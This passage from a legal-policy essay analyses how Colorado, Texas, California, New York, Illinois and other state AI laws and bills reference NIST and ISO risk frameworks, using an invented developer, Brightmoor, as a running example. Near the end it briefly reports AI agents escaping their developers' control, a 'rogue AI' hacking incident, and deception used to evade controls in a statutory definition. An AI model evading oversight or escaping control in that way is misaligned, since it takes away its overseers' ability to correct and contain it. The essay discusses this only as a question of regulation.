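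xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three weeks later, on April 9, so its lawsuit can't explain why the group dropped the frameworks. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four constitutional claims: that the act violated freedom of speech, regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection. The terms xAI called vague included "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. The US Justice Department joined the case and objected to an exception in the act for systems that increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

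None of these reported objections targeted the framework clauses, which is unsurprising because xAI sued as a developer and the act required only deployers to have a program. A ruling against the whole act would still have removed those clauses.

The attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. In late April, the federal court ordered him not to enforce the act, or any replacement passed that session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Legislators introduced the replacement on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

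The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, no required risk program and no defense for following a framework. Developers must still document their systems. Deployers must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human review the decision. The stated reasons for the change were cost, complexity and the effect on innovation. Nobody appears to have objected to NIST or ISO in particular, but without a required program, the law no longer needed a benchmark for one.

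The repeal of the 2024 act takes effect only on January 1, 2027, six months after the act's duties were due to start. Lawyers usually describe the act as repealed before it took effect, which is true in practice but not quite in form. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a set of draft rules for the new law, still relied on a power "as enacted by SB24-205". The program duty therefore seems to have been formally in effect since June 30, although the court order kept the attorney general from enforcing it and the act let nobody else do so.

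The suit was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Mills also writes, incorrectly, that following the AI RMF can be a defense under the new law. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the new law instead has him notify the company and give it 60 days to fix it. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. A company can get this time even if it has never used NIST's guidance and someone else discovered the violation, whereas the 2024 defense required it to find the violation itself and follow a framework.

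The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law exempts many industries likely to use these systems and doesn't let individuals sue. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to wait at least 12 months after publishing final rules before applying them. The attorney general's office had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and Crenshaw replied that such a promise wouldn't bind the office.

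## Texas: a NIST framework as a defense

Texas, unlike Colorado, never required companies to run a risk management program. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, bans a short list of deliberate harms and refers to a NIST document only in a clause that lets some violators escape liability. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) traces the act to a December 2024 bill that would have regulated "high-risk" systems extensively, but that the legislature later narrowed.

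The act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to get people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also forbids systems whose sole purpose is to violate constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes, and systems meant to discriminate unlawfully. If a hiring tool rejects more women than men, that alone does not prove an intent to discriminate.

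Only the state attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days' notice. If the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix, the attorney general can't sue. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

### Four ways to discover a violation

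Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" any of the following:

- Feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes a violation has occurred.
- Testing, including adversarial and red-team testing.
- Following guidelines set by state agencies.
- An internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

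The last item in the official text is confusing because it opens with the condition about NIST and puts the words "an internal review process" at the end, more than thirty words later. Several commentators have read the condition as a separate defense. Fryc describes an affirmative defense for companies that comply with NIST's framework, and Ferraro and Saber list compliance as an alternative to discovering the violation. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) quotes the item in full but still presents compliance as a separate safe harbor, a reading that gives the item's final words no grammatical role.

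The text does not support that reading. If compliance were enough, the words "an internal review process" would have no function, and the item would not fit grammatically after its lead-in, "discovers a violation of this chapter through". The drafting history also counts against it. In the bill as introduced, reproduced in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025), the same item covered a company that used an internal review process "and is otherwise in compliance with" a framework. No court appears to have ruled on the question, but a company that follows the Profile and never finds its own violation should not count on this defense.

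The introduced bill also required, in substance, that the company had discovered "and cured" the violation, while the enacted act requires only discovery. Read literally, the act protects a company that finds a violation and lets it continue. The change may have been deliberate, because a company that cures within the 60 days can't be sued anyway, and some violations can't be cured. To avoid that result, a court could read "liable" as referring only to penalties and order the company to stop.

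The feedback route is also very broad, because a complaint from anyone qualifies in Texas, while Colorado's repealed defense covered only feedback that the company had encouraged. A court would almost certainly refuse to count the attorney general's notice as feedback, since that would give every defendant a defense, but read literally, the notice is feedback from a person who believes a violation has occurred.

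### Discovering what one intended

A defense based on discovering a violation fits poorly with a law that requires intent. A company that causes one of these harms by accident hasn't broken the law, and a company whose leaders planned the harm already knows about it. The defense makes most sense for a large organization in which a few employees act deliberately, their intent counts as the company's, and the legal department finds out later.

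In such a case, internal review is often the most likely way to find the violation. Testing can show that a model treats older applicants worse, but the evidence that somebody wanted this result is in emails and design documents. The NIST condition therefore applies to the route a company accused of intentional wrongdoing may need most. A company can easily avoid the condition where testing would also reveal the problem. For example, if its audit department runs matched job applications through a hiring tool, the company has tested the tool and can rely on that test without following NIST's guidance.

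Compliance records may be more useful for disputing intent than for establishing the defense. Ferraro and Saber advise companies to document their compliance with a framework and the intended purpose of each system. If a company can show that it checked for bias every quarter and paid to reduce it, the attorney general will find it harder to prove that the company intended to discriminate. That evidence helps even if the company followed only half of NIST's suggestions.

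The act also contains a rebuttable presumption that a person used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". Nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care, so the presumption is probably left over from the broader bill.

### Complying with suggestions

The introduced bill named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. The enacted version names the Generative AI Profile instead, although some summaries still refer to the AI RMF. The Profile suits several prohibitions because its list of risks includes abusive sexual content and advice on self-harm. But the act covers all kinds of AI, and a bank whose credit model produces only a score would find little use for a document on generative AI. The bank would do better to rely on the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework.

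Unlike Colorado's act, the Texas act sets no test of equivalence for these other frameworks, so a company may choose the least demanding one it can show is recognized. The act doesn't specify who must recognize it. Adoption by many companies or citation by several governments would be good evidence, but a framework that a trade group published last month would probably not qualify.

The act refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, so the standard changes whenever NIST revises it, and companies don't get the year to adapt that Ohio allows. If NIST replaced the Profile on a Monday, a company that discovered a violation on Tuesday would, on a strict reading, have to comply substantially with the day-old version to use the defense. A court could rely on the word "substantially" to avoid this result. The act also identifies the Profile by its full title, which could raise doubts about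 whether it covers the next edition if NIST drops "artificial intelligence" from the title to follow the White House's new terminology, though a court would probably accept a renamed successor.

"Substantially complies" is the hardest of these phrases to apply. Texas courts usually take substantial compliance with a statute to mean meeting its essential requirements, but the Profile has no requirements, only 200 or more suggested actions. Wasil and colleagues credit NIST's framework with giving companies a common language for discussing risk, which is useful but hard to judge compliance against.

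Counting completed actions would be a poor test, because a company could complete 180 easy ones and omit the few that mattered. A court would be more faithful to NIST's intent if it asked whether the company considered the suggestions, decided with reasons which ones applied and carried those out. The company would make the first selection, and the court would decide whether it was reasonable for that system. Companies would therefore have a large say in the standard used to judge them. A judge could limit that by focusing on the actions related to the alleged violation, such as the company's measures against sexual deepfakes in a case about them.

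The best evidence of compliance would be a record that predates the dispute and lists each suggested action, the decision on it, the person responsible and the result. NIST doesn't certify compliance, so both sides would probably hire experts. A company that relied on ISO/IEC 42001 could show compliance more easily, because it could produce its certificate. In an investigation, the attorney general can ask for performance metrics, known limitations, descriptions of safeguards and other documents that are reasonably necessary. Documents showing that a company's internal review was thorough may also prove the violation.

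The enacted text doesn't assign the burden of proof. The introduced bill used the term "affirmative defense", which would have put the burden on the company, but the legislature removed that term. A Texas court would probably still put the burden on the company, because the company is claiming an exception and holds the records.

### Brightmoor in Texas

Brightmoor, the invented developer that skipped a biological-weapons test, did not violate the Texas act by doing so. Skipping a test may be careless, but it isn't an intentional effort to encourage violence. If a customer uses the model to make a pathogen, another clause protects Brightmoor from liability under the act for other people's prohibited uses. A survivor could still sue for negligence, and Brightmoor could not use the NIST defense in that suit because it covers only actions by the attorney general.

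Suppose instead that two Brightmoor employees tune a hiring tool to mark down applicants over 50 because a customer in Dallas asked for it. Brightmoor's lawyers find the employees' messages during an internal review. The jobs have gone to other people, so the violation can't be cured, and the attorney general sues. To use the defense, Brightmoor has to show that it substantially complied with the Profile or another recognized framework.

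If Brightmoor chooses the Profile, the attorney general can point out that it never made the plan NIST suggests for testing weapons misuse. That plan has nothing to do with age discrimination, but the act refers to the whole Profile. Brightmoor would answer that the act requires only substantial compliance and that it carried out the actions on bias.

If Brightmoor's engineers had found the problem by running test applications, the choice of reading would not matter. If a newspaper had found it, Brightmoor's compliance with the Profile would protect the company only on the commentators' reading. Otherwise, its lawyers would have to argue that the reporter's phone call counted as feedback.

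### The bills of 2026

Several bills introduced in 2026 would have given companies a similar advantage in lawsuits by injured people, where damages can be far larger than Texas's penalties. The texts of the Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills offer a rebuttable presumption that the product is not defective, which is weaker than the safe harbor from product liability suits that Fryc describes.

| Bill | Presumption | Outside guidance | Status |
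|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590 | Product is not defective | Industry best practices, with the latest AI RMF as an example | Sent to a Senate subcommittee in February; no recorded vote by mid-April |
| Maryland HB 712 | Product is not dangerous or defective | Industry best practices | Hearing in February; no later action on record |
| Vermont H.792 | Product is not defective | Industry best practices | Referred to committee in January; no later action on record |
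| Washington HB 2157 | System or program meets related requirements | Latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework | Died in the House |

The two Illinois bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) and a companion with the same presumption, would reward a developer that tested and audited its system "consistent with industry best practices, such as the latest version" of the AI RMF. Vermont's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026) and Maryland's *Civil Actions* (2026) use the phrase "industry best practices" but neither define it nor mention NIST. All four bills also require the developer to have reduced foreseeable risks "to the extent possible" and disclosed them.

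The presumption would protect developers less than it seems to. Under the bills, an injured person already has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that a safer design was feasible. The bills also leave existing product liability law in place. Maryland applies strict liability to defective products, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), so a plaintiff there might avoid the presumption by suing under that law.

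The drafting is careless in places. The Illinois presumption for developers refers to what "that deployer" has done, which matters if the developer doesn't operate the system itself. The bills in all three states would also require a plaintiff with a design claim to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable uses of its product, when the sponsors must have meant that the developer failed to account for them.

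None of these bills appears to have become law. The Illinois bills were still gaining sponsors in April, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026), and can formally remain pending until the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. Vermont's probably died when the legislative session ended in the spring. Washington's passed a House committee but never reached a floor vote, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2157* (2026).

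*Substitute House Bill 2157* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) dealt with discrimination, as Colorado's act did, and improved on that act in one respect. It made NIST's and ISO's texts, rather than the statute itself, the standard for judging whether another framework was good enough for a deployer's risk program. A second presumption, for AI systems, had no such test. It applied to systems "in conformity with" a framework "or parts thereof", and only to "related" requirements. That limit is sensible, because a company that follows advice on testing earns no presumption about its notices to consumers. But NIST and ISO wrote these documents mostly about how organizations behave, and it is unclear how software conforms to a standard on assigning responsibilities and auditing management.

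Representative Keaton's amendment to *SHB 2157* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) would have removed the link, so that a company complying with any recognized framework would be presumed to comply with the whole law. It would also have added the EU AI Act to the list of frameworks. The House never considered the amendment. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, testified against the original bill despite the presumptions it already contained, arguing that its definitions were vague and its requirements burdensome.

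### Effort and paperwork

A company that looks for problems in its own products creates evidence that others can use against it, which gives it a reason not to look. The best argument for Texas's defense is that it offsets this disincentive. The defense also lets a small company ignore NIST without breaking the law, and the legislature doesn't have to decide which of 200 suggestions should bind everyone.

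The Maryland Association for Justice, an organization of trial lawyers, supported most of HB 712 in its testimony, *Civil Actions* (2026), but asked legislators to delete the presumption. It objected that developers would benefit from following internal procedures "regardless of whether the product still harms users". The association overstated the change when it said that manufacturers currently have to prove their products safe, since plaintiffs in Maryland normally have to prove the defect. *HB 712 (Grammer)* (2026), from the industry group TechNet, opposed the presumption for the opposite reason, objecting that many AI applications have no established best practices and that the bill didn't specify how much evidence would rebut it.

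The trial lawyers' worry about paperwork is more convincing for deployers than for developers. In Illinois and Vermont, a deployer would only need to have "designed and implemented" a suitable policy, while Maryland's bill would also require it to have followed the policy. Developers would have to show that they had reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible, and a developer that can prove this has little need for a presumption. Texas guards against empty paperwork differently, by requiring a company to have found the violation. This safeguard would be stronger if the company also had to address the violation.

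If Vermont's bill were law, Brightmoor would struggle to qualify for the presumption after its customer made the pathogen. Three of five competitors ran a test that Brightmoor didn't run, so the survivor would argue that Brightmoor's testing fell short of industry best practice. Under Illinois's bill, Brightmoor could answer that the AI RMF is the bill's example of best practice and doesn't name that test, but it would still have to show that it had reduced the risk as far as possible.

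The Illinois and Vermont bills require a data sheet that includes red-team test results, and the developer must put the sheet's information prominently in the product's terms and conditions. Neither bill exempts dangerous details. If Brightmoor ran the test, it might therefore have to tell every customer how its model had helped testers with a biological weapon, or lose the presumption.

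## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: a duty to disclose how standards are used

Texas rewards a company that can show it followed a NIST framework. California and New York ask less of large AI developers on this point, requiring them to publish how they use outside standards and then do what they have published.

Wiener wrote California's SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047, whose early versions would have required developers to implement all covered guidance. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

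Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, meaning its protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

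The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights. The act does not mention NIST or ISO, and it does not define any of the three kinds of outside guidance.

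### What "approaches" requires

Read narrowly, the clause requires only a description, so a developer can comply by writing that it has studied the AI RMF and decided not to use it. The attorney general could answer that a company can't describe how it approaches incorporating standards unless it incorporates some, and that the act requires courts to construe it liberally.

The narrow reading is probably right. The same list includes "using third parties" to assess risks, but another clause requires developers to report "the extent to which" outside evaluators took part. That clause would be odd if the list already required every developer to hire them. The legislature also avoided making best practice binding elsewhere in the act. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and they are "encouraged, but not required" to make it match industry best practices.

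However, a developer complies only if its published framework contains actual protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

The developer also decides which edition of a standard applies. A framework that cites "AI RMF 1.0" refers to that edition, but one that cites "NIST's AI RMF" may refer to whichever edition is current, so NIST's next revision could change what the company has promised. A careful lawyer would name the edition and revisit the choice in the yearly review the act requires.

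### How a description becomes a duty

A developer that departs from its published framework violates the act, even if nobody is hurt. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million. For example, if a company states in its framework that it will carry out the plan for testing weapons misuse suggested in NIST's Generative AI Profile, that commitment turns NIST's advice into a legal duty for the company.

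The act also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. An exception protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but it covers only statements. A company that wrongly believes its engineers ran a promised test may therefore have a defense for misleading the public, but it has none for skipping the test.

A separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers. The penalty clause does not cover them, so they face no penalty under that clause for violating the ban.

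A developer's employees can tell whether it ran a test as promised, which outsiders can seldom do. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

American privacy law has worked in a similar way since the 1990s. Federal law set few general rules for what websites did with personal data, but the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that broke their own privacy policies, as it did with GeoCities in 1998. Many companies learned to write policies that promised little. SB 53 gives developers the same incentive, although they must address all ten matters.

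### Where the duty stops

How much a framework binds a company depends largely on its verbs. The attorney general can enforce a promise that the company "will run" a test, but a statement that it "draws on" a standard is hardly a promise, since nobody could prove that the company had failed to do so.

A company can also write an exception into its framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer that uses such a clause is still complying with its framework, so one company's lower standard can spread to others without anyone breaking the law.

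The company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it has to publish the new framework and a justification "within 30 days", though no official has to find the justification convincing. The act does not specify whether the old framework binds the company until then. If it doesn't, a developer could drop a test on June 1, release the model on June 2 and tell the public at the end of the month. A court should prefer to read the old framework as binding until the new one is published, because a duty to follow a published framework means little if an unpublished one can replace it.

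### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Anthropic has also held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, so it can cite an auditor's finding on that standard. It has called for a national transparency law with flexible requirements that can adapt "as consensus best practices emerge", which implies that the consensus is not complete.

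OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names more sources. It describes the company's approach as "informed by" frontier safety laws and emerging standards, including ISO 42001 and the NIST AI RMF. It also draws on industry best practices and on a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for "responsible scaling policies", which tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. This is a fair response to California's requirement that developers describe their approach. But "informed by" doesn't specify which of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories the company carries out, and a prosecutor would have difficulty basing a case on it.

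OpenAI published that document in May 2026 and kept it separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The split may limit the company's legal exposure, because if only the governance document is its "frontier AI framework", OpenAI can break a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating the duty to comply.

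The attorney general would have a good reply, because SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition whatever the company calls it. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would apply to both documents in any case.

### Is there an industry consensus?

The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" implies that developers agree on something, and they mostly agree on the outline of a safety policy. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice". METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in 2025 and found many common elements, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting a release.

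Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents to the safety measures in a draft of the code. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is useful evidence that the measures are feasible but weaker evidence of consensus, since five is a minority of the companies and a relevant passage may commit a company to less than the measure would.

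Developers' frameworks agree less on how to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In 2025, the policies of the five best-known American developers differed on this. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each drew up their own list of capability levels that triggered stronger protections. OpenAI sorted capabilities into "High" and "Critical". Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, a test that is easier to pass once a competitor has released something similar. For some misuse risks, xAI aimed for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests.

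A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other, because xAI's measures how often a model refuses, while Meta's measures how much the model adds to what is already available.

In December 2025, researchers working with the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A policy combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent, 17 points more than the strongest single policy. This gap suggests that the companies do not follow a common set of best practices.

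That same month the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta grades in the D range. Both assessments reflect their graders' views of what companies should do, and both came before OpenAI's new document. The differences between companies matter more than the scores themselves, because stricter or more lenient graders would probably still have found large gaps.

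Developers' frameworks may come to resemble one another more than their practices do. METR (2025) has released sample framework language that any company may copy, including sections on accepting risk and choosing qualified evaluation teams. METR notes that the text is not necessarily its view of an ideal framework. If several developers adopted it, an official comparing their frameworks could wrongly conclude that they follow the same practices.

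This disagreement would have left developers unsure of their duties under SB 1047's March text. It causes them little difficulty under SB 53, because a developer can write that it sees no consensus on a topic and describe its own method.

### New York's detour

When Newsom signed SB 53, New York had a stronger bill awaiting its governor's decision. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology lobbying had weakened California's law. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York soon followed that blueprint. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*,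 2026).

| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in 2025 | RAISE as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Follow one's own framework | Keep reasonable safeguards; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Follow one's own framework |
| Outside standards | Describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating them | Account for industry best practices in a yearly review | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" incorporating them |
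| Who is covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with very large spending on computing | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

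The amended act mentions standards more prominently than the 2025 text did, but it removes the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, which is the most important loss. Under that ban, a court could have found a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer had fully followed its own protocol. The court could have used competitors' practices or NIST's guidance to help decide what was reasonable.

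Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. The amended act also lacks some smaller provisions from earlier versions. The bill as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. The amended act requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years but creates no similar right to see it. An earlier text from the New York State Senate also covered models made by distillation, meaning training on the outputs of a larger frontier model. The amended definition depends only on computing power.

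The public gained a little in exchange. The earlier text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the amended act lowered the threshold to more than 50.

The remaining difference from California on standards is in the wording. California asks for a developer's "approach" to incorporating standards, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incorporating them. A developer can answer a question about its approach with a statement of attitude. Under New York's wording, it should have to say which standards it uses, which parts and for which models. A bare statement that its approach is "informed by" the AI RMF would probably not be enough. But a developer could still write in detail that it had reviewed three standards and adopted none.

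Companies will probably write one framework for both states, so New York's wording may also set the level of detail in California.

### Who can make rules about standards

No California agency can tell developers which standards to use. The state's Office of Emergency Services can make rules recognizing federal incident-reporting requirements as equivalent to the state's, but this power does not cover the contents of a developer's framework. From 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on updating the definitions of frontier models and developers, taking account of "widely accepted national and international standards". This advice concerns only who the law covers, and only the legislature can act on it.

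New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and developers pay the costs. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists this office among the protections that go beyond California's. The office may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and may consider further reporting or publication requirements.

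The office could probably use that power to require every framework to name the edition of each standard it uses, or to explain each part of the AI RMF that the developer leaves out. Requiring developers to adopt the AI RMF would be much harder to defend, because the statute requires them only to describe how they handle standards. But requiring an explanation for each omission might have a similar effect, since some companies would find it easier to follow a part of the AI RMF than to tell the public why they hadn't.

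### The first year of enforcement

The attorney general appears not to have brought a case under SB 53's penalty clause in 2026, but one early dispute shows what such a case would look like. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the misalignment safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The company denied violating the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that OpenAI required those safeguards only when a model combined such cyber capabilities with the ability to act on its own for long periods.

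Under SB 53, a court would have to interpret a developer's framework much as it interprets a contract. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favor the public. But they usually read a law that imposes penalties in favor of the defendant, so a developer with a poorly drafted framework might well win.

The Hugging Face attack in July showed another limit. California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That is unsurprising given the act's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialized. A model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls can count without injury, but only if it shows a materially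 greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

OpenAI responded to the incident by asking California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

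The California Attorney General's Office announced the November lawsuit over the attack in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The Attorney General alleges in the suit that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's caption cites only unfair competition and nuisance law, although the allegation sounds like an SB 53 violation.

Those laws gave the state broader claims and remedies than SB 53, which provides for a penalty but no court order and covers a company's policies only where they form part of its framework for catastrophic risk. Unfair competition law also lets a judge order a company to change its practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control that injures nobody is not by itself a reportable incident, so the company may have had no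 duty to report any of them.

### Is disclosure enough?

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed using California's law as a national model, arguing that a company can comply while doing almost nothing to prevent a disaster. ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York had passed it, because its duty to take reasonable precautions "would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public". It also wanted federal agencies to be able to start formal standard setting, drawing on the best practices in companies' commitments, and then hold companies to the resulting standards.

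The amended RAISE Act has made this criticism stronger, because ARI's preferred alternative no longer exists in New York. "Almost nothing" is slightly too harsh, since a developer must have some thresholds, assessments and safeguards, and must follow them. But the act sets no minimum for any of these, and a cautious company that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little.

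Defenders of the law reply that nobody knows enough yet to write the minimum. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the law should begin with required disclosure, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as a question California still has to settle.

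The reply is convincing about standards. If every large developer must explain which practices it uses, a legislature can see within a year or two which practices most developers share, and then require those by name. SB 1047 tried to require consensus practices before anyone could observe the consensus. The published frameworks also help injured people, because SB 53 preserves other legal remedies and their lawyers can show a jury what competitors said they did.

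It is less convincing about whether companies keep their promises. A framework is evidence of what a company intends to do, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit of what the company does. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted summaries. If that is accurate, even an official with the legal power to demand evidence has trouble getting it, and a law that relies on companies' own accounts will produce a record that favors them.

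California's legislators are already considering changes. On December 7, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in the State Assembly. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in his commentary *RTFB*, saying that it "brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been in the first place".

### Brightmoor writes its framework

Brightmoor, which has revenue of $900 million, has to publish a framework before it releases its model. It still wants to skip the biological-weapons test that three of its five comparable competitors run. Its lawyers consider three drafts.

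In the first, Brightmoor writes that it follows ISO's management standard, has reviewed NIST's final framework and draft guidance on misuse, and uses its own biological test instead of the one some competitors run. This complies with SB 53. From January 2027, it also complies with the RAISE Act if the description is detailed enough. Brightmoor can release the model, but journalists, customers and a future plaintiff can read what it decided.

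The second draft says only that Brightmoor "incorporates industry-consensus best practices where appropriate". California's attorney general could call that misleading, but would first have to show that a test run by three of five companies reflects industry consensus. Under SB 1047's March text, three companies were enough to make the test a best practice. In this case, Brightmoor can reply that the other two don't run it and that its statement is qualified by "where appropriate". New York's office could object that the sentence contains no detail.

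In the third draft, Brightmoor promises to run the competitors' test. If it then skips the test, it has departed from its framework and owes California up to $1 million. The test costs $2 million, so breaking the promise would be cheaper if that were the only penalty. If Brightmoor also announces that it followed its framework, knowing that it didn't, it commits a second violation, with a penalty of up to another $1 million. From 2027, New York could seek as much as $4 million for the same two violations.

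Brightmoor could instead amend the third draft before the release and publish a justification. Saying that its scientists had developed a more sensitive test would satisfy the act if it were true. If the company really wants to launch a month earlier, giving that reason would also comply, but inventing another would risk a penalty for misleading the public. Brightmoor's lawyers recommend the first draft.

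## Illinois SB 315: auditors and designated federal guidance

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act copies most of the text of California's law and adds a requirement for outside audits. California and New York rely largely on a developer's own account of whether it followed its published framework. DLA Piper (2026) calls SB 315 the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits.

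New York and California had both considered requiring audits but did not enact the requirement. New York's bill required them as introduced, but an amendment removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In California, SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. A 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed them until 2030 to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final act doesn't require them.

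### What the auditor checks

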